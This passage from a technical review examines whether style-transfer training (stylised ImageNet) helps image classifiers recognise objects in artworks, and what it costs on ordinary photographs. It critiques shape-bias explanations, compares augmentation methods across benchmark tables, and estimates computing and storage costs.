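SIN-only training added 54 points on stylised photographs, 4 on ImageNet-R and 6 on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because the stylised test has only 16 broad categories, while ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000. (The SIN accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues reported aren't comparable either, because they counted the top five guesses among 1,000 classes.) But the plain network started at about the same accuracy on stylised photographs and ImageNet-R, so it had similar room to improve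 on both. SIN-only training removed about 85% of its errors on stylised photographs and 6% on ImageNet-R. The number of classes is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs removed 46 of the 54 points that joint training had gained on stylised photographs, but only about half of the smaller gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. If the same knowledge were behind all three gains, we would expect them to shrink by similar proportions. Some of what a network learns from SIN is therefore probably specific to the look of AdaIN's output.

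Accuracy on stylised photographs is also a poor guide when choosing between networks. DeepAugment with AugMix did far worse than SIN training on stylised photographs but better on both collections of renditions. Gavrikov and Keuper found that across all 48 networks, scores on most of their tests rose and fell together, but scores on stylised photographs didn't.

A similar gap appears with pictures from diffusion models. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated test pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with and without other generated pictures. Adding these pictures to the training data improved results by 17 points on the generated test set but by only 1 point on ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of objects in varied settings.

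The same study found that SIN training slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-D, from 10.2% to 8.8%. This may be only weak evidence against the idea that SIN training teaches a network to cope with unfamiliar textures in general, because more than three quarters of the test pictures have an unusual background, not an unusual texture or material. ImageNet-D also contains only pictures that several other networks had misclassified, so small differences between such low scores may not mean much.

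### Does shape bias cause the gains?

The usual explanation for the gains on real artworks is that repainting teaches the network to use shape instead of texture. Somavarapu and colleagues looked for evidence of this by measuring shape bias in the three ResNet-18 networks from their experiment on PACS sketches. They tested the networks on cue-conflict images, which they made by applying textures to the sketches with the slow optimisation method of Gatys and colleagues.

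They also tested what information the networks' features contained. They froze each network and trained a new final layer on its features, once to name the shape in a cue-conflict image and once to name the texture. This test, called a probe, can detect information in the features even if the network doesn't use it in its own answers.

| Training | Shape bias | Probe for shape | Probe for texture | Accuracy on sketches |
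|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 5.2% | 47.0% | 100% | 65.7% |
| Colour jitter, flips and crops | 8.6% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 71.9% |
| The same, with stylisation | 29.1% | 59.1% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Shape bias rose along with accuracy on sketches, as the explanation predicts. But a probe could still identify the texture from the stylised network's features 99% of the time. Somavarapu and colleagues suggest that the final layer learns to ignore texture information that the features still contain. If so, stylised training mostly changes which features a network uses. The probe is an easy test, though, since even an untrained network reached 64%.

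The results show only a loose correlation between shape bias and accuracy. Colour jitter, flips and crops raised accuracy on sketches by 6 points while shape bias rose by only 3, so something besides shape bias must have helped. The stylised network had a shape bias of 29%, so it still followed texture far more often than shape. Stylisation also changes colours and makes the training pictures more varied, and either effect could have raised accuracy independently of shape bias.

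#### Raising shape bias without restyling

Separating these effects requires raising shape bias without varying the style. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) did this with edge maps, which are white outlines on a black background. Edge maps have no natural texture and all look alike in style, so training on them should encourage a network to use shape without exposing it to varied styles.

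One study trained ResNet-18 networks on altered versions of about 26,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The altered versions included edge maps, stylised photographs, edge maps repainted in the styles of paintings, and half-and-half blends of the repainted edge maps with the original photographs, which restored the natural textures. Each network trained first on altered pictures, then on a mixture of altered pictures and ordinary photographs.

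The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture. The last column gives accuracy on photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and frost. All the networks were about equally accurate on undamaged photographs.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
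| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on stylised photographs, but accuracy on damaged photographs was slightly lower than the ordinary network's. Repainting the edge maps raised that accuracy by nearly ten points. The blended pictures gave the highest accuracy, with only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks more robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

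This is strong evidence against the simple version of the shape explanation, but the comparison has a flaw. In the second stage of training, stylised photographs had the same weight as ordinary ones, while edge maps had only a hundredth of that weight because a higher one hurt accuracy on photographs. The edge network may therefore have lost some of what it learned in the first stage. It still gave more shape answers than the network trained on stylised photographs, so it had at least kept its shape bias.

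A bigger limitation is that results on noisy or blurred photographs may not apply to artworks. Training on edge drawings did help with real PACS sketches in the large experiment described earlier. Learning to use outlines could help with line drawings even if it doesn't help with noisy photographs.

#### Reweighting existing features

Mummadi and colleagues also tested whether a network has to learn new features to cope with stylised photographs. Most modern CNNs standardise their channels at many points, then multiply each channel by a learned scale and add a learned shift. The researchers took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only these scales and shifts on stylised ones. This can strengthen or weaken existing channels but can't change the filters that produce them.

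Accuracy on stylised photographs rose from 42% to 68%, and the number of shape answers on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130. So a network trained only on photographs already has many features useful for stylised ones, but gives them too little weight. This fits Somavarapu and colleagues' finding that texture information remains in the features after stylised training. It may also explain why fine-tuning on ordinary photographs undid so much of SIN's effect, since training that can easily shift the weights one way can presumably shift them back.

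#### Later comparisons across many networks

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, such as rotation, fog and colour changes, and tested the resulting networks on 17 sets of altered images. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the five sets that changed the style of the pictures and worse on the twelve with noise, blur and similar damage.

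This could reconcile the earlier results, since Mummadi's group tested damaged photographs and Somavarapu's group tested sketches. But one of the five style sets consists of the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. A network that gives more shape answers will usually score higher on that set, so part of the correlation arises because the same images are used to measure both shape bias and accuracy. The other four sets are sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and stylised photographs, and only the sketches are much like real artworks.

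Gavrikov and Keuper's results on ImageNet-R are more informative because a larger share of its pictures were made by people. The table lists some of their networks in order of shape bias. Adversarial training uses photographs with tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors, and the stronger version allows larger changes.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe | 17% | 41.6% |
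| Plain | 21% | 36.2% |
| Mild adversarial training | 45% | 41.0% |
| Noisy photographs | 51% | 36.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 46.8% |
| Strong adversarial training | 72% | 34.8% |
| SIN only | 81% | 40.2% |

Two networks with almost the same shape bias, 51% and 52%, differ by ten points on ImageNet-R. The modern recipe beat SIN-only training, although it produced only about a fifth as much shape bias. These results would be hard to explain if shape bias were the main cause of better recognition of renditions.

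Shape bias could still help somewhat. Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation, among models trained without adversarial training, between shape bias and average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylised photographs. The correlation would probably be weaker for real artworks alone, because SIN training greatly increases both shape bias and accuracy on stylised photographs.

Part of the trouble may be that shape bias measures which cue a network prefers, not which cues it relies on. Burgert and colleagues distinguish between the two. A network may follow texture in a cue-conflict image because the texture is more conspicuous, and still recognise the object well when the texture is missing. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture, their modern ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than the older version, but a ResNet-50 trained with a recipe from the same family had the lowest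 shape bias of all 48 networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's study, at 13%.

How much a network relies on texture is probably more relevant to artworks than how it answers when texture and shape conflict, but Burgert and colleagues didn't include a SIN-trained network in their comparison. Testing one would show whether stylised training reduces that reliance or mainly changes the network's answers in those conflicts. Kim and colleagues' 2026 criticism of the shape-bias score is another reason not to treat a higher score as progress in recognising objects in artworks.

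### Stylised photographs and paintings as training data

If stylised photographs are good substitutes for paintings, adding either to a training set should have similar effects. Lin and colleagues tested this on PACS with a ResNet-18 and about 1,500 photographs. They added either one stylised copy of each photograph or about 1,500 real paintings, then tested the networks on photographs. To make the stylised copies, they mainly used SACL, which learns each artist's style from a group of works, and picked an artist at random for each photograph.

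One test used damaged photographs, and the other used 350 photographs of the PACS classes from a different collection, which differed in viewpoint, scale and lighting. The researchers ran the same experiment on their materials dataset, with 30,000 pictures of each kind.

| Training pictures | PACS, damaged | PACS, new | Materials, damaged | Materials, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.2% | 82.6% | 54.7% | 41.3% |
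| Photographs and stylised copies | 87.3% | 77.4% | 62.7% | 34.5% |
| Photographs and paintings | 79.7% | 85.4% | 57.9% | 43.9% |
| All three | 87.3% | 83.5% | 61.5% | 41.5% |

Stylised copies helped much more than paintings did on damaged photographs, but on new photographs they lowered accuracy while paintings raised it. AdaIN copies also lowered accuracy on new photographs, so the problem isn't unique to SACL. On PACS, training with paintings raised the number of correctly classified photographs by only about ten out of 350, but the materials experiment showed the same pattern.

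Lin and colleagues suggest that stylised copies cause overfitting. A stylised copy keeps the original's viewpoint and much of its lighting, so the network trains on each scene twice as often and becomes more tied to its details. This is a good explanation for the drop. It also suggests that paintings improve results because they show different scenes, with new poses and arrangements of objects.

The researchers think a better explanation for that improvement is that painters take care over the features people need to recognise an object and leave the background vague, which helps a network learn what matters. They doubt that paintings contain more varied viewpoints than photographs, because artists follow conventions. But paintings can help without being more varied than photographs, as long as they show something that the first 1,500 photographs don't.

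A fairer comparison keeps the total number of pictures the same. Training on 750 photographs and 750 paintings gave 79.4% accuracy on damaged PACS photographs, compared with 76.2% for 1,500 photographs. Replacing the paintings with cartoons gave 75.4%, and replacing them with sketches gave 73.9%. Paintings therefore help more than extra photographs, at least for coping with damage, while simpler kinds of art can reduce accuracy. On DomainNet, replacing a quarter of the photographs with detailed, shaded sketches helped slightly, but very simple line drawings again lowered accuracy. Lin and colleagues think paintings have a useful balance of realism and abstraction.

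The networks trained on paintings also had the advantage of separate final layers for photographs and paintings, so their features could serve both without having to suit a single classifier. The networks trained on stylised copies used one final layer for everything. This is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because Lin and colleagues also tried separate layers with stylised copies and found no improvement.

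All of these tests used photographs, so they don't show how well either kind of training prepares a network for art. They do show that networks learn different things from stylised photographs than from paintings. Springstein and Althaus's detection experiment suggests that this difference matters for art too, since training on stylised photographs closed only about half of the gap between training on ordinary photographs and training on a much smaller set of labelled artworks.

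### Detail too fine to see

Some differences between stylised photographs and paintings are invisible to people. The decoders that produce stylised pictures can leave faint, very fine patterns in them, and CNNs can learn from such patterns. Lin and colleagues found that pictures from SACL contain more very fine detail than either ordinary photographs or paintings.

To test whether it mattered, they used a low-pass filter. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wavy stripe patterns, from broad to fine. The filter removes patterns with more than 60 cycles across a 224-pixel picture, or more than about one cycle every four pixels. At a glance, the filtered pictures look the same as the originals.

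They trained new networks on the filtered pictures and unfiltered ordinary photographs. Filtering removed nearly all of SACL's benefit on noisy photographs in the materials experiment and about a third of it on PACS. The other benefits hardly changed. For example, accuracy on blurred photographs of materials was 64.4% before filtering and 64.2% after, compared with 58.8% without stylised copies. So the invisible patterns mostly help with noise, perhaps because noise is also very fine detail and the network learns to disregard both.

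Lin and colleagues contrast this with paintings, which they say help with noise mainly through features people can see. Their PACS results support this, since filtering the paintings didn't reduce accuracy on noisy photographs at all. Their materials results contradict it. Unfiltered paintings raised accuracy on noisy photographs of materials from 43.7% to 49.8%, but filtered paintings raised it only to 45.0%. The filter removed about four fifths of the benefit, nearly as large a share as it removed from SACL's. The loss looks small only because paintings helped less to begin with.

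Lin and colleagues applied the filter to SACL pictures and tested only on photographs, so the filter test provides little evidence about AdaIN's gains on PACS sketches or ImageNet-R.

### Is geometry the missing part?

Style transfer leaves an object's proportions roughly unchanged, so it can't teach a network how artists distort and simplify. A cartoonist may give a dog an enormous head, reduce its eyes to two dots and leave out its fur.

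Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, argue that this problem comes from the features that training methods rely on. Many domain generalisation methods try to separate the classes better. In their view, this can't help much if the underlying features describe mostly texture. They think recognition across different kinds of depiction needs features that describe an object's structure, meaning its parts and how they fit together. One of their examples is a photograph of three pieces of food arranged as a face. People see the face because of the arrangement, although every texture in the picture is that of food.

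To test the first half of this argument, they filled the last layer of AlexNet with random numbers and never updated it. This gave each class a fixed, arbitrary direction in feature space, and the earlier layers had to learn to map pictures of that class to roughly that direction. A photograph and a cartoon of a horse could land far apart along the "horse" direction and still get the same label. The table compares this with two more elaborate methods, MLDG and MetaReg, which during training adjust the network on some kinds of picture and check it on others.

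| AlexNet on PACS | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.2% | 65.7% | 88.1% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| Random last layer | 60.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| MLDG | 66.2% | 66.9% | 88.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| MetaReg | 69.8% | 70.4% | 91.1% | 59.3% | 72.6% |

The random layer matched MLDG on average and beat both methods on sketches, but every method was still much less accurate on art than on photographs. Boulton and Hall conclude that better features matter more than a better way of separating the classes. An earlier graph model by Wu, Cai and Hall, which represents an object as a network of connected parts, is the only method they know of whose accuracy doesn't fall across depictions.

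The conclusion goes well beyond what the experiment shows. Two elaborate methods were not much better than a simple trick, but the experiment didn't test any structural features, so it can't show that structure is what's missing. MetaReg was also more than nine points better on paintings. The network with the random layer started from the weights of the plain network, which had already trained on PACS, so some of its improvement may come from the extra training. The whole comparison also uses only one small, old network and one benchmark.

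Boulton and Hall also didn't test stylised training. Cappio Borlino's group later added AdaIN to plain AlexNet training and got higher accuracy on paintings and sketches than any in the table. AlexNet's features therefore had more room to improve in 2019 than the argument implies, since changing the training pictures improved them substantially without any explicit description of parts.

Some of the failures described earlier, on abstract figures and Expressionist paintings, do look partly geometric, though unusual colours may have contributed too.

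#### Warping the training pictures

An obvious response is to warp the training photographs as well as restyle them. Golpayegani and colleagues included several warps among their 39 augmentations but did not combine them with style transfer. Grid distortion stretches some parts of a picture and squeezes others, while an elastic transform makes it look wavy. The table shows average accuracy on their five style sets for some of the augmentations that change the picture's position or geometry.

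| Augmentation | Accuracy on the style sets |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Grid distortion, resized to fit | 29.3% |
| Grid distortion, edges repeated | 30.1% |
| Rotation | 30.7% |
| Zoom | 31.7% |
| Vertical shift | 32.6% |
| Horizontal shift | 33.2% |

Grid distortion hardly helped, and sliding the picture sideways did better. The elastic transform lowered accuracy over all 17 test sets by 3.5 points. The small gains in the table may overstate how much warping helps, because the networks with augmentation had twice as many training pictures as the one without.

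Grid distortion is a poor imitation of what artists do, because it bends a dog and the sofa behind it in the same arbitrary way, while a caricaturist picks out a distinctive feature and exaggerates it. Four of the five style sets keep natural proportions or come from style transfer, so coping with exaggeration wouldn't improve a network's accuracy on them. A better test would combine warping with stylisation and measure accuracy on cartoons or caricatures.

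Diffusion models can change shapes more naturally, but the gains Li and colleagues measured with them don't show the effect of shape alone, because the generated pictures also differed in style and background.

In Burgert and colleagues' shuffling tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised objects much better when their parts were in the wrong places than when the parts themselves were damaged. A cartoon dog's enormous head may therefore be a smaller problem than eyes drawn as two dots. If so, stretching whole photographs is the wrong remedy, and training pictures would need to show the many ways artists simplify an eye, a paw or a wheel. Real drawings already do this, which may be one reason why even a few labelled artworks are so useful.

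## What stylised training costs on ordinary photographs

Training a ResNet-50 only on stylised photographs lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones by about 16 percentage points. The table compares the training schedules of Geirhos and colleagues, who measured the ImageNet accuracies. Gavrikov and Keuper produced the other two columns by running the same networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs, and on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. All the figures count only the network's top prediction.

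| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.13% | 63.14% | 41.12% |
| SIN only | 60.18% | 48.61% | 39.76% |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 74.59% | 62.43% | 46.91% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 76.72% | 64.65% | 43.55% |

Adding ordinary photographs to the training set recovered 14 of the 16 points, and fine-tuning on them recovered the rest. Even on damaged photographs, the network trained only on SIN was slightly less accurate than the plain one. Damage reduced its accuracy by less, but its accuracy on undamaged photographs was much lower to begin with.

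### Why losing texture costs accuracy

Suppose the shape of a dog narrows its breed down to two equally likely candidates, and its coat identifies the right one 90% of the time. A network that uses the coat gets 90% of these photographs right, and one that ignores it gets 50%. In SIN the coat has the texture of a random painting, so training only on SIN doesn't teach a network to use it.

BagNets, which see only small patches, show how thoroughly SIN-only training removes this ability. A BagNet with nine-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary photographs, but only 10.9% after Geirhos and colleagues retrained it on SIN. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 82.6%, because it can also combine information over larger areas.

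Joint training probably works so well because the network can learn to use texture when a picture looks like an ordinary photograph and other features when it has the odd colours and smears of a stylised one. That would explain why the jointly trained network did as well on stylised photographs as the SIN-only network and 14 points better on ordinary ones. It still scored 1.5 points below the plain network on ordinary photographs, perhaps because the same features have to work for both kinds of picture.

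Across their 48 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy on ordinary photographs falls as shape bias rises, and they report no significant outliers. But the size of the loss varies a lot, and a network can have a moderately high shape bias without losing much accuracy. A network trained on noisy photographs had a shape bias of 51% and classified 67.2% of ImageNet images correctly. One trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a shape bias of 52% and classified 75.8% correctly, almost as many as the plain network.

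### The schedule that appears to be free

Shape-ResNet, which was trained on both datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, beat the plain network by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on ImageNet-V2. Geirhos and colleagues took the ImageNet result as a sign that SIN may help improve ordinary accuracy.

The comparison isn't fair, because Shape-ResNet started from a fully trained ImageNet network and then trained for another 105 epochs. When Nuriel and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-50 for 300 epochs without stylised photographs, it reached 77.1%, beating Shape-ResNet. Small differences also arise by chance or from minor changes in training. For example, two plainly trained networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection scored 76.15% and 75.81%. So there is little reason to attribute the extra 0.6 points to stylisation, though the result does show that a network can regain all the accuracy it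 loses to stylised training.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet to recover accuracy on ordinary photographs can undo the shape bias learned from stylised ones. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained on SIN and then fine-tuned on ImageNet in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. It classified cue-conflict images by texture 79.7% of the time, about as often as a network that had never trained on stylised photographs. The network trained only on SIN had classified them by shape 81% of the time.

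It isn't clear whether they tested Shape-ResNet itself or a network that had skipped the joint stage. This makes little difference, because Gavrikov and Keuper measured Shape-ResNet's shape bias at about 20%, against 21% for the plain network. The full title of the 2018 paper includes the claim that increasing shape bias improves accuracy, but Shape-ResNet, the only one of its SIN-trained ResNet-50s that beat the plain network on ImageNet, had no extra shape bias left.

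Chen and colleagues also compared each channel's output with images in which people had marked objects, parts, colours and textures, then labelled the channel with the concept it matched best. Oddly, the SIN-only network had more colour and texture channels than the plain one and fewer object channels. Fine-tuning on ImageNet brought back object and part channels and reduced the number of texture channels.

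The labels may be misleading, though. One AlexNet channel labelled "spiralled", a texture, also responds to car wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed 18 answers that had matched the shape of a cue-conflict image and 22 that had matched the texture, so a channel labelled as a texture can evidently help a network recognise shapes.

Shape-ResNet kept about half of the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which matter more than shape bias for recognising artworks. The longer training may explain some of what it kept, but higher accuracy on photographs doesn't always carry over to renditions. Another network in the collection, trained with a modern recipe, got 77.6% on ImageNet but did no better than the plain network on ImageNet-R.

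Compared with stopping after joint training, fine-tuning gained 2.1 points on ordinary photographs but lost 2.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on damaged photographs. If the recogniser is mainly for art, it is probably better to stop after joint training. A shorter fine-tuning run might give a better balance, since 60 epochs is long enough to undo much of the effect of joint training.

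Stylised training looks better when judged by object detection in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used each network as the backbone of a Faster R-CNN detector and tested it on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. AP50 was 70.7% with the plain network and 70.6% with the SIN-only one, so the large loss in classification did not occur in detection. Joint training raised AP50 to 74.0%, and Shape-ResNet reached 75.1%. Extra training alone is a less convincing explanation for the gains here, because the SIN-only network also had 60 extra epochs and gained nothing.

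### When the loss is larger or smaller

Stylised training should reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs more when a task relies more on texture and colour. Brochu's four datasets are a good test of this because shape alone is enough to distinguish types of dice, but many dishes can't be distinguished that way. The table gives ResNet-34's accuracy on ordinary photographs, using top-five accuracy for dog breeds and food.

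| | Trained on photographs | Trained on stylised photographs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (6 types) | 99.94% | 99.76% | 99.97% |
| Cats and dogs | 99.15% | 97.77% | 99.07% |
| Dog breeds (120) | 94.58% | 85.54% | 92.63% |
| Food (101 dishes) | 92.90% | 77.00% | 89.73% |

Stylised training barely reduced accuracy on dice but reduced it by 16 points on food. Training on both photographs and stylised images removed most of the loss, but the network still made about 36% more errors on dog breeds and 45% more on food than one trained on photographs alone. These two tasks also have far more classes than the others, so texture may not be the only reason their accuracy fell more.

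SqueezeNet, a much smaller network than ResNet-34, lost 22 points on dog breeds after training only on stylised photographs, while ResNet-34 lost 9. SqueezeNet also lost 3 points on dice, even though recognising dice takes little texture information. Part of the loss in small networks may therefore come from the difference between stylised and ordinary pictures rather than from losing texture as a clue.

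Texture should matter for recognising materials, and Lin and colleagues' networks lost 7 points on new photographs of materials when stylised copies joined the training set. Nuriel and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they tested how well a network's features identify kinds of surface. Accuracy was 89.2% with the plain network's features and 88.7% with Shape-ResNet's. They take this as evidence that stylised training sacrifices local texture, but the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. Shape-ResNet is also the SIN-trained network least likely to show a loss, because it had 60 epochs of fine-tuning. A network trained only on SIN would be a better test.

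The amount of training data matters as well. Chun and Park's StyleAugment, which takes its styles from other photographs in the batch, raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8% on a set of 54,600 ImageNet photographs in nine broad categories. On the full ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 68.3% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 73.8%. On the smaller set, the extra variety presumably reduces overfitting enough to outweigh the lost texture. The full ImageNet has over a million photographs and 1,000 classes, so there is less overfitting to prevent and more need for fine detail.

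Some of the loss of accuracy on the full ImageNet may be unrelated to style, because Chun and Park used the usual random changes in colour and lighting to train the plain networks but not the StyleAugment ones. They also suspect that AdaIN damages the pictures. On the small dataset, the edge-preserving method did much worse on damaged photographs but slightly better on ordinary ones, at 94.1%.

### Photographs in the artwork experiments

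The experiments that measured gains on artworks mostly found small losses on photographs. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested their networks on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, style transfer raised the error from 7.9% to 8.9%, while it lowered the error on renditions by more than five points. This is probably not independent evidence. Their style-transfer network has the same accuracy on ImageNet-R as the jointly trained network of Geirhos and colleagues, so it may well be the same network.

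Cappio Borlino and colleagues used smaller datasets and trained their own networks. The table shows their results on photographs.

| | Without stylisation | With stylisation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS photographs, AlexNet | 89.78% | 88.34% |
| PACS photographs, ResNet-18 | 95.83% | 94.95% |
| Office-Home, Real-World | 75.72% | 75.00% |
| Office-Home, Product | 73.50% | 72.95% |
| VLCS, average of four photograph collections | 72.49% | 72.31% |

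Accuracy fell slightly in every row, but these figures don't measure the usual loss for a network trained on photographs. Photographs were the held-out domain in the PACS test, so the network's PACS training used only paintings, cartoons and sketches. Any knowledge of photographic texture it could lose came from its earlier training on ImageNet. The Office-Home tests are a little closer to the usual case, since the network trained on one collection of photographs and was tested on another. But that group stylised only 10% of the Office-Home images, and a higher share might have lowered accuracy further.

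Stylisation changed accuracy on each VLCS collection by more than it changed the average. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points on one collection and 1.6 on another, and lowered it by 3.1 and 1.2 on the other two. Because an average over several collections may be a poor guide, anyone who adds stylised photographs to a working recogniser's training data should test it on their own photographs.

### Methods without the loss

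Permuted AdaIN, which occasionally swaps channel statistics between images inside the network, slightly improved accuracy on ordinary photographs. Nuriel and colleagues trained each ImageNet network for 300 epochs both with and without the swaps, so longer training can't explain the difference. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.7% for ResNet-50, from 78.1% to 78.8% for ResNet-101 and from 78.3% to 79.1% for ResNet-152. All five networks they tested on CIFAR-100 improved too.

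The swaps may make a network depend less on the overall look of a scene. The plain network labelled a photograph of a shark on land "pillow", while the network trained with swaps recognised the shark. But in a photograph of an ostrich behind a fence, the plain network recognised the ostrich and the other labelled the image "chainlink fence". The method is safe only when swaps are infrequent, as accuracy fell below 75% when the chance of a swap was more than about 10%. Its gain on ImageNet-Sketch was small.

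Several other methods improved accuracy on renditions with little or no loss on photographs. One is shape-texture debiased training, which uses pictures that have one object's shape and another's texture, and labels them with both classes. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this version, as well as one that labels only the shape and one that labels only the texture. They also tested NoisyMix, which combines noise with blended images.

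| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.2% | 36.2% |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 74.6% | 41.6% |
| Mixed pictures, shape label | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Mixed pictures, texture label | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Mixed pictures, both labels | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Modern recipe | 80.3% | 41.6% |

With shape labels, training on the mixed pictures gave most of SIN's benefit on renditions without worse results on photographs. Adding texture labels gained 0.7 points on photographs and didn't worsen results on renditions. This is some evidence against the worry that a network which learns to name textures, as in StyleMix, will do worse on art. However, the networks come from different research groups with different training schedules, so differences of less than a point don't mean much.

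The last row is the least favourable to joint SIN training. A modern general-purpose recipe matched it on ImageNet-R and was nearly six points better on photographs, though about one point worse on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding stylised photographs to that recipe might still help, but joint SIN training on its own is no longer a good choice for a ResNet-50.

Another way to limit the loss is to normalise ordinary and stylised photographs separately. Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's average over the whole batch. If a channel averages 4 on ordinary photographs and 10 on stylised ones, an evenly mixed batch has an average of 7. Subtracting 7 centres the ordinary photographs on −3 and the stylised ones on 3, so the later layers have to handle both. If the network keeps a separate average and standard deviation for each kind, both are centred on zero, and it can use the statistics from ordinary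 photographs when it classifies photographs.

AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, keeps separate normalisation statistics for ordinary and adversarial images. Chen and colleagues note that it improved accuracy on ordinary photographs for some network designs but not for ResNets. A real painting is neither an ordinary photograph nor a stylised one, so it isn't obvious which set of statistics the network should use for it.

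These figures all come from CNNs, and transformers may lose a different amount of accuracy. Eisenhardt and colleagues found in 2026 that stylisation helped a vision transformer on real street photographs, but they didn't show whether it got worse on the computer-game images it was trained on. Stylisation removes texture, so networks that depend less on texture should lose less accuracy. In Burgert and colleagues' 2025 tests, CLIP's transformer depended on texture much less than an older ResNet-50 did.

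### Computing time and storage

Stylising a dataset once is cheap compared with training on it. At the speed Huang and Belongie measured for AdaIN, the whole of ImageNet takes a little under ten hours on one graphics card. Nuriel and colleagues needed 108 hours on four cards to train a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs, which is about 1.4 card-hours per epoch. At that rate, joint training on SIN and ImageNet takes about 130 card-hours, and the full Shape-ResNet schedule about 216, on top of training the original ImageNet network. (These are rough estimates, because the two groups' hardware differed.)

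Restyling half of the photographs in every epoch would take 12 days over 60 epochs, more than three times as long as the training itself. Jackson and colleagues' faster method would cut this to about 21 hours.

A stored copy also takes disk space. AdaIN's output for SIN is 224 pixels square, so each picture needs about 150 kilobytes before compression and the whole set about 190 gigabytes. Saving the pictures as JPEGs usually makes them several times smaller. DeepAugment needs two distorted copies of the dataset, so it takes more space than SIN. Permuted AdaIN and MixStyle store no pictures.

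Less obviously, the small size of the stored pictures limits the variety of the random crops that networks usually train on. Brochu's stylised pictures had already lost their edges and much of their resolution, so he cropped them less, keeping at least half of each picture. For most of his ordinary photographs, a crop could be as small as a third of the picture.
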